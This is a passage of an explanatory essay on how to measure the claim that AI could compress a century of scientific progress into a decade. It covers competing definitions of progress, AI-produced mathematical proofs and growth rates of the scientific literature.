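# How to measure "a century of scientific progress in a decade"

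## What does "a century of progress in a decade" claim?

The compression claim is that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will produce a century of progress in roughly a decade. Its best-known form comes from an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei's claim was about biology and medicine. Philosophers and journalists have since made similar claims about science and technology as a whole, often using the same slogan.

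The claim compares two speeds of scientific progress, which requires a unit of progress, such as papers, discoveries or productivity. Science has no agreed unit. In autumn 2026, according to the Hindustan Times article *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers*, OpenAI published solutions to more than 300 open mathematical questions in a single day. Someone who counts solved problems might credit that day with years of progress, while someone who counts only the theorems that other mathematicians go on to use would have to wait, possibly for a long time, before crediting it with any.

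The claim also needs a baseline rate, which is the speed of progress, in a given unit, to compare the AI period against. It also needs a defined set of fields, a start date for the decade, and a rule for whether an advance counts when somebody makes it or only when people use it.

### The main wordings

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, predicted that AI would deliver within 5-10 years what human biologists "would have achieved" on their own in the next 50-100. He calls this the "compressed 21st century". The 5-10 years begin when "powerful AI" arrives, a term he prefers to artificial general intelligence. *Dario Amodei, The Adolescence of Technology*, a short reader's summary, describes powerful AI as a system that is smarter than top humans across most domains, acts on its own over long stretches, uses digital tools, coordinates many copies of itself and works much faster than a person.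 Amodei also calls it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He has in mind a virtual biologist that designs experiments and runs them, through lab robots or by directing human staff, rather than a better tool for analysing data.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse gave the claim a much wider scope in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (March 2025). They ask readers to imagine every scientific, intellectual and technological development they would expect by 2125 if progress continued at roughly the last century's rate, and then to imagine all of it happening within ten years. They think this is more likely than not. To convey the scale, they replay the century after 1925 at ten times its real speed: physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926, the first atomic bomb test follows in early 1927, and astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929.

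An older wording of the claim does not mention a century. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024) asked AI researchers to assess the argument that, if AI systems do nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress "more than an order of magnitude faster" within five years. The median respondent gave the argument roughly even odds of being broadly correct.

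Amodei has moved towards the wider scope. In January 2026 he published a second essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which according to Techno-Science's *What if AI made researchers and engineers more indispensable than ever?* extended the prospect to scientific and economic progress. Amodei's new essay also describes the first as having suggested enormous advances in biology, neuroscience, economic development, global peace, and work and meaning. In 2024 he had treated these areas very differently from one another. He applied the 50-100 years only to biology and neuroscience, was less confident that AI could fix inequality and economic growth, and saw no strong reason to think it would favour democracy and peace.

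Amodei's argument for a tenfold speed-up depends on features of biology, above all that a few new tools and techniques, found by small numbers of people, drive most progress in the field. It would need further work to apply to steelmaking or particle physics. MacAskill and Moorhouse give their own argument for the wide version, but their conclusion also applies Amodei's "country of geniuses" to technological progress in general, so a reader could easily mistake the two claims for one.

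| | Amodei, 2024 | MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025 | Grace and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | None fixed; major discoveries and cures serve as examples | A broad list of ideas and inventions in the text; productivity in the model | "Technological progress", left undefined |
| Baseline rate | What human biologists would have achieved unaided | The last century's rate, continued | The rate before the feedback loop |
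| Fields | Biology and medicine, including neuroscience | Everything, averaged | All technology, including AI |
| Start of the clock | Arrival of powerful AI | AI research effort equals human research effort | AI does nearly all research and development |
| Knowledge or use | Working treatments, short of worldwide use | Both, without a clear line | Open |

### Fields, clock and use

The two versions of the century claim differ on which fields must advance. MacAskill and Moorhouse take overall progress to be an average across fields, and they accept that a century's worth could arrive with no progress in medicine, provided that mathematics, computer science, theoretical economics and the simulation-heavy sciences advanced far enough. Such a decade would confirm their claim and refute Amodei's, while a decade in which biologists cured most diseases and other fields carried on as before would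 do the reverse. A surge of new theorems is therefore evidence for MacAskill and Moorhouse's claim but little evidence for or against Amodei's.

The start of the decade is harder to pin down. In October 2024 Amodei thought that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, and on an aggressive timeline he put the medical gains 7-12 years from the time of writing, between 2031 and 2036. In January 2026, in a passage that skybrian reproduces in *Dario Amodei — The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that powerful AI might be one to two years off, or considerably further. His uncertainty is reasonable, but nobody has agreed on a test for when powerful AI exists. The five properties need not arrive together. According to the reader's summary mentioned above, tool use is well in progress, but long autonomous work is still a significant obstacle. A defender of the claim could therefore keep saying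 for years that the decade has not begun.

MacAskill and Moorhouse start their decade when AI research effort matches human research effort. They express AI research effort as the number of remote human researchers who could make an equivalent contribution. This is a cleaner definition, but the number would also have to be estimated. They separately suggest agreeing in advance on a trigger for warning governments in time, such as AI automating half the labour of machine learning researchers. A trigger like that would also work as the start of the decade.

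Measuring the claim also requires deciding how to count AI's contributions before the decade begins. Amodei's baseline is what humans could do "unaided", so the protein structures that biologists have already obtained from AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's prediction system, belong neither to the baseline nor to the compressed decade. A baseline extrapolated from recent data would include them, which would raise the rate of progress against which the AI period is compared.

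Everyone who makes the claim mixes knowledge with its use. Amodei separates developing a cure from eradicating the disease, and his prediction is about the first. But it includes clinical trials, which he thinks could take about a year from end to end for a drug that works very well. Some of the results he hopes for would not be visible in time. For example, he notes that researchers might double the human lifespan within the window without being able to know it yet.

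MacAskill and Moorhouse have a bigger problem here, I think it is fair to say an unresolved one.

The paper's list of developments from the past century includes quantum theory, but also national electricity grids, the uptake of human rights and the spread of state communism, which all involve people adopting something. Its formal model measures progress by total factor productivity (TFP), the part of economic output that measured labour and capital do not explain. TFP rises only when firms put an idea to work. Yet the paper also argues that abstract fields can make up for slower progress elsewhere in the average, and that argument is about knowledge. A century of advances in pure mathematics with nothing built on them would count as progress under that argument but barely raise TFP in the model.

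### Stock, flow and the two readings of "a century"

Even with all of this settled, "a century of progress" can mean two different amounts. A stock is the amount that exists at one moment, such as the number of drugs doctors can prescribe today. A flow is the amount people add to the stock over a period, such as the number of new drugs in a year. A century of progress is a hundred years of flow, so its size depends on whether the yearly flow stays the same or grows with the stock.

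Take a quantity that stands at 100 and grows 2% a year, so that the present flow is 2 units a year.

On the constant-amount reading, a century of progress is 100 times the amount now added in a year. At 2 units a year, that is 200 units, which triples the stock from 100 to 300.

On the constant-growth reading, a century of progress is one hundred years of growth at the current percentage rate. A stock of 100 that compounds at 2% a year grows to about 724 (100 × 1.02¹⁰⁰), a 7.2-fold increase.

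Fitting the first amount into ten years requires a steady 20 units a year, ten times the present flow. Fitting in the second requires a yearly growth rate *r* that satisfies (1 + *r*)¹⁰ = 1.02¹⁰⁰, so 1 + *r* = 1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.219, or growth of about 22% a year. Multiplying the 2% by ten falls a little short, since ten years at 20% yield a 6.2-fold rise, or about 92 years' worth. In the tenth year of 22% growth, the stock would gain about 130 units, 65 times the present flow.

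The gap between the readings depends heavily on how fast the quantity grows now:

| Present growth per year | Century, constant amount | Century, constant growth | Yearly growth needed to fit the latter into ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.5-fold | 1.6-fold | 5.1% |
| 1% | 2-fold | 2.7-fold | 10.5% |
| 2% | 3-fold | 7.2-fold | 21.9% |
| 5% | 6-fold | 131-fold | 62.9% |

The choice between the constant-amount and constant-rate readings hardly matters for a slow-growing quantity, but for a fast-growing one it can determine whether the claim holds. If a quantity that had been growing 2% a year tripled in ten years, that would be a full century of progress on the constant-amount reading but only about 55 years on the constant-rate reading. The constant-amount reading is always easier to satisfy when the quantity is growing, so people who want the claim to come true have a reason to prefer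 it.

Amodei's arithmetic follows the constant-amount reading. He guesses that powerful AI could raise the rate of major biological discoveries at least tenfold, and concludes that the next 50-100 years of progress would then take 5-10 years. This works only if human biologists would otherwise have kept making such discoveries at about the present pace. If they would have sped up over the century, ten times today's rate would not be enough. In September 2026, he described AI-powered biology as being on an "exponential trend", which suggests growth by a constant percentage, but the Hindustan Times article reporting this does not specify what quantity is growing.

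In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that TFP would grow 1.25% a year without AI, and they count years of progress along that path. A century of progress is then a 3.5-fold rise in TFP, which would take about 13% growth a year for a decade. Their conservative scenario, in which research effort grows fivefold every year, ends with TFP at around 50 times its starting level, which they count as more than 300 years of progress. Under the constant-amount reading, the same rise would count as about 3,900 years.

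Which reading makes sense often depends on the unit. A percentage growth rate requires a total, which economists have for output. Nobody has an inventory of all the discoveries ever made in biology, so for discoveries we can only multiply the number made each year.

### The compression factor

The compression factor is the number of years the progress would have taken at the baseline rate, divided by the number of calendar years it took. A century of progress in a decade is a factor of 10. Amodei's ranges could give a factor anywhere from 5 (50 years of progress in 10) to 20 (100 years in 5), but his tenfold rate of discovery suggests that he means 50 years in 5 or 100 years in 10.

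The compression factor is an average over a whole period, so it can differ from the speed of progress at any one moment, which is what Grace and colleagues asked about in their survey. If the pace of progress rose in a straight line from its normal level to ten times that over five years, technological progress would be an order of magnitude faster by the end, as in the survey question. But the five years would have contained 27.5 years of progress, for a compression factor of 5.5.

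The factor also doesn't show how long the period is. Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5-10 years, which he grants may sound absurd, but he is very sceptical of 100 years in one. Both have a factor of 100 if the first takes ten years. He treats them differently because experiments take time, and researchers have to repeat them a certain number of times to learn what they cannot deduce. No amount of intelligence removes that delay. Many lines of work can run in parallel during it, so a long enough period can hold an enormous amount of progress, but a single year may be too short for even one line of work to finish.

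## What counts as progress in science?

Anyone can calculate a compression factor for anything countable, including things that have little to do with scientific progress. Philosophers of science have argued for decades over what scientific progress is, and they have four main answers: theories get closer to the truth, knowledge accumulates, scientists solve more problems, or scientists understand more. All four concern cognitive progress, meaning improvement in what scientists believe, know or can explain. On these views, longer lives and higher productivity are effects of progress rather than progress itself.

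The modern debate goes back to Karl Popper and Thomas Kuhn. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Progress* recounts, they agreed that scientists keep rejecting and reinterpreting earlier results, so science does not grow simply by adding new truths to old ones. Popper thought that successive theories could still approach the truth, while Kuhn judged progress by how well theories solve problems.

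### Closeness to the truth

Newton's mechanics is strictly false but was still a great advance on Aristotle's, so a theory of progress has to explain how one false theory can improve on another. Popper's explanation was that the better theory keeps all the true consequences of the worse one, adds no false ones, and either gains some true consequences or loses some false ones.

In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that this definition never ranks one false theory above another. Suppose A and B are both false, and B has all of A's true consequences plus a further truth *t*. Since B is false, it entails some falsehood *f*, and so it also entails "*f* and *t*". That conjunction is false, and A does not entail it because A does not entail *t*. So B has a false consequence that A lacks. A similar argument shows that B cannot lack one of A's false consequences without also lacking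 one of its true ones.

Later philosophers replaced Popper's definition with measures of distance from the truth. Someone who says the solar system has nine planets is wrong, but closer to the true number, eight, than someone who says twenty. In *Optimistic Realism about Scientific Progress*, Niiniluoto defends the view that progress is increasing closeness to the truth, or truthlikeness. The best argument for this view is that the practical success of science would be a miracle if its theories were nowhere near true. Sceptics answer that most successful theories of the past turned out to be false. Niiniluoto thinks this record supports optimism, because later theories improved on the ones they replaced.

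Theories about the number of planets are easy to compare because there is only one number to get right. If a theory is right about masses but wrong about forces, we have to decide how much each counts before we can say how far the theory is from the truth. Miller also showed that describing the same facts in different terms can reverse which of two theories is closer to the truth.

On this account, measuring progress means tracking the error in accepted theories and predictions. The closest practical measure is the performance of technologies, since more accurate theory often allows more precise devices. It is only a rough measure, because engineers also improve devices by trial and error.

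### Accumulated knowledge

Bird (2007), in *What is Scientific Progress?*, argued that scientific progress is the accumulation of scientific knowledge. Knowledge requires good grounds as well as true belief. Bird imagines a community that forms its beliefs by a worthless method, such as astrology, and by luck gets only true ones. A careful thinker then convinces everyone that the method is worthless, and they drop the beliefs. If progress means getting closer to the truth, the community progressed while it trusted the method and regressed when it stopped. Bird thinks this is the wrong way round.

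A defender of truthlikeness can reply that the lucky astrologers were not doing science, so a theory of scientific progress need not cover them. Darrell Rowbottom went further in *What scientific progress is not* (2010), arguing that unjustified beliefs can themselves be progress and that false beliefs can promote it. Bird accepts that false beliefs can promote progress, but something can promote progress without being progress itself, as buying a telescope does.

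False theories are a problem for Bird too, since nobody can know something false. He replies that scientists can know that a theory is *approximately* true. In *What is theoretical progress of science?*, Saatsi argues that knowledge is not the whole story, because a new theory can correspond better to unobservable reality than its predecessor without anybody gaining new knowledge. Bird restated his view in a 2022 book, *Knowing Science*. Critics of the book have likewise objected that he faults his rivals for crediting achievements that fall short of knowledge, when some real progress seems to consist of such achievements.

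Someone measuring progress Bird's way should count each well-supported result once. The closest measure is the number of scientific papers, after removing repeats and findings that do not hold up. But this count would give a fact about one beetle the same weight as the structure of DNA, since both are knowledge.

### Solved problems

Kuhn held that later theories are better tools for solving puzzles, and saw no need to add that they are nearer the truth. Larry Laudan developed the idea in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977). He judged a theory by the number and importance of the empirical problems it solves, minus the number and importance of the anomalies and conceptual difficulties it creates. On this view, Ptolemy's system of circles moving on larger circles solved the problem of why planets sometimes appear to move backwards, whether or not the circles exist. The approach is attractive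 because it lets us recognise progress without knowing the truth, which we usually don't know.

Bird objects to defining progress as solving problems by scientists' own standards. Medieval scholars, including Nicole Oresme, believed that hot goat's blood splits diamonds. By this definition, a scholar who explained why to his colleagues' satisfaction would have made progress, and whoever later showed that the blood doesn't split diamonds would have set science back by removing the solution.

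Yafeng Shan's newer version, which he calls functional, is partly a response to cases like this. For Shan, science progresses when scientists define and solve problems in useful ways, meaning that other people can reliably repeat the work and that it leads to further problems and solutions, including in other areas. An explanation of something that does not happen does badly by that standard.

Measuring progress this way would mean counting solved problems, weighting them by importance, and subtracting those that a new theory can no longer solve. The closest existing measures are patents for practical problems and lists of major discoveries for theoretical ones. Where one problem ends and another begins is a judgement call, so anyone who wants a larger total can split problems more finely.

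### Understanding

Finnur Dellsén proposed in 2016 that science progresses when understanding increases, where understanding is the ability to explain and predict things correctly. He points to cases where understanding increases without knowledge, and the reverse. In 1905 Albert Einstein explained Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a fluid, as the result of collisions with molecules, when some prominent scientists doubted that molecules existed. On Dellsén's view, physicists understood more from that point, although they arguably did not yet know that the explanation was right. A coincidental correlation in a large dataset, on the other hand, can add to what scientists know without helping them explain anything.

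Idealisation is another argument for his view. Physicists explain the behaviour of gases by treating molecules as points without size, though no physicist believes they are. A defender of Bird can reply that people who accept an explanation without believing it could just as easily accept a bad one, so something like knowledge is needed to distinguish real understanding from the feeling of it.

In *The Noetic Approach*, Dellsén gives a version that emphasizes the public record over what scientists themselves understand. On this view, progress consists in making scientific information publicly available so that relevant members of society can increase their understanding. A discovery therefore doesn't count as progress until it is published, but it can then count before anyone has absorbed it.

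An ideal measure of scientific progress would test what people can explain now that they could not explain before, but nobody does this for a whole field. Among the practical units, major discoveries come closest to this ideal if scientists rank them, because scientists tend to value findings that explain many others.

### A predictor that nobody can explain

Suppose an AI system could always correctly predict from a molecule's description whether it is poisonous, but neither its builders nor any chemist could explain why. Existing systems that predict protein structures in bulk are a partial example.

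On the truthlikeness account, the system produces progress as soon as chemists accept its answers, because they then hold true beliefs about more molecules, even though their general theory of toxicity is no closer to the truth than before.

On Bird's account, it matters when the system is tested, because testing can turn its answers into knowledge without changing them. Until chemists have checked it against new molecules, they are in the same position as the lucky astrologers. Once it has a long record of correct answers, they have good grounds for believing the next one, much as people learned temperatures from thermometers before anyone had a good theory of heat.

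If progress means solving problems, the system seems to make progress, since it answers the question "is this molecule poisonous?" It fits Laudan's version of this view less well, because he says that theories solve problems, and the system offers no theory. On Shan's version, much depends on whether chemists can build further work on the answers.

The system counts as the least progress on Dellsén's account, which measures progress by understanding. Chemists can use the system to predict toxicity, but they can't explain any more than they could before, and prediction is only part of what Dellsén means by understanding. If the system's answers later help a chemist find the mechanism, the progress happens then.

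### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for determining whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth, one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that it does not, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). A fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth outside force can speed up without limit in a finite time while its total energy stays finite. Roughly 10,000 AI agents found the proof in about 88 hours. Another model then took 17 hours to write it in Lean, a programming language in which software checks every logical step. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

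The agents' approach relies heavily on earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). The two had combined infinitely many well-behaved solutions into one that blows up, but their construction needed a badly behaved outside force. The remaining step was to make that force smooth.

Lean checks only the statement typed into it, so people must confirm that this statement expresses the problem they meant. It also does not check the accompanying paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that OpenAI's written proof does not match the Lean code. One lemma in the written proof controls the derivatives of a function by using four additional derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean theorem needs five. A bound on the pressure also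 has a different form and rests on a different argument. They claim that the Lean check is no evidence that the written proof is right, but they do not claim that the written proof is wrong.

The mismatch is less damaging than it sounds. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen, one of the three, thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI e Navier Stokes in 88 ore* reports that Camillo De Lellis, a mathematician who has run a seminar on the paper, considers such mismatches normal in the field and the overall strategy fairly robust.

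Clay has not yet accepted the Navier-Stokes solution. Its rules require two years in print and general acceptance among mathematicians, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. The institute wrote on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" (*Navier-Stokes Announcement*, 2026), but on 4 December it still referred to "claims" (*Millennium Prize Problems Update*, 2026). The theorem has a machine-checked proof, and most of the mathematicians quoted in public believe it, but the written argument has not been machine-checked. In November Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge claimed a stronger result, with no outside force, but they had not released a data file that others need to check it.

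Human understanding of the proof has moved more slowly. Two weeks after the announcement, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard told NPR that it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from the proof (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that the 166-page paper "is not written for humans". By November, De Lellis's seminar understood the general strategy well, although its members still didn't understand many details. The title's "learned nothing" was therefore too strong even in the autumn, and it will probably become less true.

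On Bird's account, the proof counts almost fully as progress, because mathematicians now have excellent grounds for believing something they did not know before. The same is true on the problem-solving account, at least in Laudan's version, but Shan's usefulness test can't be applied until someone uses the method elsewhere. On the truthlikeness account, the proof was progress because mathematicians changed their minds. Córdoba recalls that ten years ago nobody believed in a Navier–Stokes singularity.

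Dellsén's account gives the paper partial and growing credit. The paper is public, as his later version requires, but it does not enable much understanding because specialists can barely read it. OpenAI's claimed proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the foundation of particle physics, is mathematically sound did worse by this standard. When Mint published *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* in November, the committee that had vouched for the result had released the Lean code but not the 1,147-page written proof, which its members did "not claim to fully understand".

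The accounts disagree even more about the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. In November Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a machine-checked proof that he found with the company's Claude model, and conceded that he did not yet fully understand it. Maynard said in Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, "We really wanted to know why it was true." Almost every mathematician already believed the hypothesis, so the proof barely changed beliefs and counts as little progress on the truthlikeness account, while Bird would count it as a major gain in knowledge.

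### What this means for the compression claim

Suppose mathematicians without AI solve ten notable problems a year and understand every solution. In a decade with AI, they obtain proofs for 1,000 such problems and understand the ideas behind 200 of them. That is a century of progress in a decade if we count solved problems (a compression factor of 10), but 20 years of progress if we count solutions that people understand (a factor of 2). These numbers are invented, but the two measures will diverge whenever AI proves results faster than people can understand them.

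History does not help much in choosing between the two figures. For most of the past, a mathematician could check a proof only by following it, so convincing people of a result also meant explaining it to them. A count of past theorems is therefore a baseline for both knowledge and understanding, and nobody had to say which one they cared about. With AI, the same count may track only knowledge.

On the understanding account, the compression factor is also limited by how fast people can learn, which is not true on the other accounts. AI might raise this limit by writing much better explanations. One way to check whether specialists understand a result is to see whether they can reconstruct the main argument without the AI and use its ideas on a different problem.

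Whether people understand a result matters less for Amodei's claim, which is mostly about treatments. A cure that works for unknown reasons is still a cure, and doctors used general anaesthetics for over a century without knowing how they worked. Understanding matters more for MacAskill and Moorhouse's claim, because they allow abstract fields to make up for slow progress elsewhere, and AI is already producing results in those fields that people cannot follow. They need to specify whether such results count in full.

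Medicine has no equivalent of Lean. However many correct but unexplained predictions a machine makes about which drugs will work, they do not count as knowledge on Bird's account until trials or a strong enough track record give grounds for believing them.

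## Could we count scientific papers?

Papers are the easiest unit of progress to count. Scientists have published them since the 1660s, and several organisations index them. Their number is also the closest measure we have of progress as Bird defines it. We have a better baseline rate for papers than for most units, because people have measured the growth of the literature for more than seventy years.

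### How fast the literature grows

Many of the early estimates came from the historian of science Derek de Solla Price. In *Quantitative Measures of the Development of Science* (1951), he tracked the cumulative number of entries in *Physics Abstracts*, a journal of summaries, from 1900 onwards. Between the world wars, the total followed an exponential curve very closely. The cumulative number of papers on determinants and matrices, a small branch of mathematics, also grew exponentially from 1760 until about 1880. Both literatures doubled roughly every ten or eleven years. After 1880, mathematicians continued to publish on determinants and matrices, but the number of new papers per year stayed steady. Price thought this was because the research front had moved on and the topic had stopped attracting new people.

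De Solla Price (1965), in *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science*, put the doubling time for the whole of science at 10-15 years and traced this growth back almost to Newton's day, a nearly millionfold increase. But growth in the United States, the Soviet Union and parts of Europe had lagged behind the old curve since about 1950, and he expected something close to a breakdown there within 30-45 years. Elsewhere, he pointed out that another hundredfold increase would require two scientists for every person.

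The world's scientific literature kept growing anyway. In *Growth rates of modern science*, Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020) combined the Dimensions, Microsoft Academic, Scopus and Web of Science databases. The longest series begins in 1670, the shortest in 1905, and all of them run to 2018. They filled in the missing early years with statistical estimates and fitted one model to the cumulative totals. The cumulative number of papers grew by 4.10% a year, doubling every 17.3 years. Exponential growth fitted better than a curve that levels off towards a ceiling.

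That average covers periods with very different growth rates. The stock grew 2.87% a year up to the Napoleonic Wars, 5.62% during the industrial revolution, 3.78% from 1881 to 1952 and 5.08% since. An earlier paper with the same main title, by Bornmann and Mutz (2014), gave only 2.96% a year for 1980-2012, using Web of Science alone. Bornmann and colleagues attribute the difference to the longer period covered by their newer study. That can't be the whole explanation, because their figure for the years since 1952 alone is also higher than 2.96%.

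Newer series count the papers published each year. Tijssen, van Wijk and Yegros (2026), in *Growth of global science*, found that yearly output in Web of Science grew 5.5% a year from 2000 to 2021. *Discovery* (2026), from NCSES, the statistics agency of the US National Science Foundation, uses a selection of journals and conference proceedings from Scopus. Its world total rose from 2.19 million articles in 2014 to 3.53 million in 2024, about 4.9% a year, and authors in China and India account for roughly two thirds of the increase. For 2023, Tijssen and colleagues cite a 5% fall in output, which they attribute to the pandemic, whereas the NCSES series shows a rise of about 1.5%.

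No database indexes every paper. *The oligopoly of academic publishers persists in exclusive database* (2024) reports that Web of Science holds about 43 million articles from 1980-2021, while Dimensions and OpenAlex hold around 80 million each. The gap is widening because Web of Science has added few journals in the past 25 years. Anyone who tests the compression claim by counting papers has to name the database in advance, because otherwise they could choose the one that gives the answer they like.

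| Series | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth in a century | Yearly growth needed to fit that into ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bornmann and Mutz, 1980-2012 | 2.96% | 24 years | 18-fold | 34% |
| Bornmann and colleagues, all years | 4.10% | 17 years | 56-fold | 49% |
| NCSES, 2014-2024 | 4.9% | 15 years | 115-fold | 61% |
| Bornmann and colleagues, since 1952 | 5.08% | 14 years | 142-fold | 64% |
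| Tijssen and colleagues, 2000-2021 | 5.5% | 13 years | 210-fold | 71% |
| Price, up to the 1940s | 6.5-7.2% | 10-11 years | 550- to 1,000-fold | 88-100% |

The last two columns extend each rate, and they use growth in yearly output in place of growth in the stock of papers. The two rates match only when growth has been steady for a long time. Still, based on competent counts, a century of papers could mean anything from an 18-fold to a 1,000-fold increase.

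### A tenfold decade

At 4.1% a year, the literature would grow about 56-fold over a century (1.041¹⁰⁰). To do that in ten years, it would have to grow about 49% each year (1.041¹⁰ ≈ 1.49), the same percentage it now grows in a decade.

Suppose AI immediately raises the number of papers published each year tenfold and keeps it there for ten years. A normal year adds 4.1% to the stock of papers, so each of these years adds 41% of the starting stock and all ten add 410%. The literature ends up 5.1 times as large as it was. On the constant-amount reading, this is a century of progress. On the constant-growth reading, it is about 40 years of progress (ln 5.1 ÷ ln 1.041), a compression factor of 4. At the post-1952 growth rate of 5.08%, it would be about 36 years.

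To reach the full 56-fold increase with a steady yearly output, scientists and their AI systems would have to publish about 133 times as many papers each year as they do now. Based on the Scopus count, that would be about 470 million articles a year.

### Do more papers mean more first-rate findings?

Price recognized the main difficulty with his method, which was that it gave every paper the same weight although some were obviously much more important than others. He argued that this did no harm as long as the mix of good and bad papers stayed the same, but there are several reasons to doubt that it has.

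One problem with counting papers is that scientists decide how many papers to split their work into. Tijssen and colleagues found that the number of papers per university researcher in OECD and associated countries rose from 2.0 in 2000 to 3.3 in 2021, though it has levelled off since 2015. They suggest that better working methods, more collaboration and more outlets may explain the rise. Collaboration matters because a paper with ten authors can count as a publication for each of them. A 2016 study by Daniele Fanelli and Vincent Larivière, which Bornmann and colleagues discuss, followed more than 40,000 scientists and found that, after adjusting for co-authorship, individual publication rates had not risen over the twentieth century and had mostly fallen. The literature seems to have grown mainly because there are more scientists.

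Fraud is another problem. NCSES warns that paper mills, businesses that produce fake articles and sell places on the author list, reportedly double their output every 1.5 years, and that AI-generated text complicates the count further. To address this, NCSES also reports highly cited articles, the top 1% by citations in each field and year. This is useful for comparing countries, but it can't show whether the world is making more important discoveries, because the number of papers in the top 1% grows at the same rate as the total.

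The philosopher Nicholas Rescher proposed a law for how first-rate findings depend on the size of the effort. Owen Cotton-Barratt, in a post for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, explains how Rescher arrived at it in his 1978 book *Scientific Progress*. Rescher observed that first-rate discoveries came at a roughly steady rate while the resources going into science grew exponentially. A quantity that rises in a straight line while another rises exponentially is proportional to the other's logarithm, so he concluded that

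F = K log R,

where F is the number of first-rate findings so far, R is the resources and K is a constant for the field. Under this law it takes a doubling of resources to get a fixed number of further findings, however large the resources already are. Going from one million papers' worth of research to two million brings as many as going from two million to four million.

Cotton-Barratt reached the same law before he had read Rescher, by assuming that a field contains many separate problems, some of them thousands of times harder than others, and that researchers generally solve the easier ones first. Each doubling of effort then brings roughly the same number of new problems within reach. He cites new drug approvals in the United States, which have risen roughly linearly while spending has grown exponentially, although he notes that other things may be holding approvals back.

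If we use the literature as a stand-in for resources, we can apply Rescher's law to the tenfold decade. In a normal year the literature grows 4.1%, which produces K × ln 1.041 ≈ 0.040K first-rate findings. The tenfold decade produces K × ln 5.1 ≈ 1.63K, or about 40 years' worth. The constant-growth reading of papers gives the same result, because under the law a hundred years of first-rate findings at the present rate always requires a hundred years' worth of percentage growth in the literature. So if Rescher is right, people who care about first-rate findings can't use the easier, constant-amount reading for papers.

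Wagner-Döbler (2001), in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, tested the law on nineteenth-century mathematics and physics. It held except in the early phases of each discipline, where a square-root law fitted better, but the yearly relationship between (logged) manpower and first-rate contributors fluctuated a lot. He also counted people rather than findings, and Cotton-Barratt doubts that this is a good proxy for progress. When Wagner-Döbler looked at new formulas, theorems and axioms in mathematics, he found constant or increasing returns. Whether the law holds therefore depends heavily on how important a result must be to count as a finding.

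Rescher also held that the higher the standard of quality, the more slowly the findings that meet it accumulate, according to a review of his later book on measuring knowledge in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The reviewer mainly objects to how Rescher measures importance, which is by how much space a finding would get in an ideal textbook and how often people would cite it. A tool that does one job nothing else can do may be more important than a tool people use every day, and scientists sometimes cite work only to attack it. In *Epistemetrics* (2006), Rescher himself called it "something of an oversimplification" to treat knowledge as first-rate information, since findings range from small to large.

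The law also describes a period in which effort grew by a few percent a year, so it may not hold for a sudden tenfold jump. It assumes that extra effort is like existing effort, but Amodei argues in part that AI would be better than human biologists at finding the few tools that drive most progress. If so, K would rise, and the decade could produce more than 40 years' worth of first-rate findings. But if the extra papers are worse than the present ones, the literature is no longer a reasonable stand-in for R, and the total could be lower.

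### Price's square-root rule

Price wrote in 1965 that about half of the literature comes from roughly the square root of the number of authors. With a million scientists, a thousand would write half of the papers, and he guessed that those papers would contain 70-80% of what mattered. His claim was about authors and journals, but people sometimes quote it as a rule about findings, with half of the output coming from the square root of the total.

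Price's square-root rule looks too extreme when applied to authors. The blog Nintil summarises a 2014 study by John Ioannidis and colleagues, who counted about 15 million scientists who published anything between 1996 and 2011. Under the rule, about 3,900 of them, the square root of 15 million, would account for half the papers. But the 150,000 who published in every one of those years, nearly forty times as many, accounted for only about 40%. Price's rough point about importance held up better, since the same 1% of scientists accounted for 87% of the papers with more than 1,000 citations.

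If the stock of first-rate findings grows with the square root of the literature, the tenfold decade multiplies that stock by √5.1 ≈ 2.26, while a normal year multiplies it by √1.041 ≈ 1.020. The decade therefore brings about 62 years' worth of first-rate findings at the present yearly rate, compared with 40 under Rescher's logarithmic law. Wagner-Döbler found the square-root pattern in young disciplines, so AI might compress progress more in new fields than in old ones, even with the same increase in papers.

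### Counting concepts

Another approach is to measure the range of concepts that papers cover. Milojević does this with the titles of journal articles in *Quantifying the “cognitive extent” of science and how it has changed*, an essay for the OECD. Software picks out phrases that name something specific, such as "scanning tunnelling microscopy", and ignores general words such as "study". She then counts the different phrases in a sample of 10,000, taken from about 3,000 articles. A higher count indicates a wider range of concepts. Because the sample is always the same size, publishing more papers doesn't raise the count by itself.

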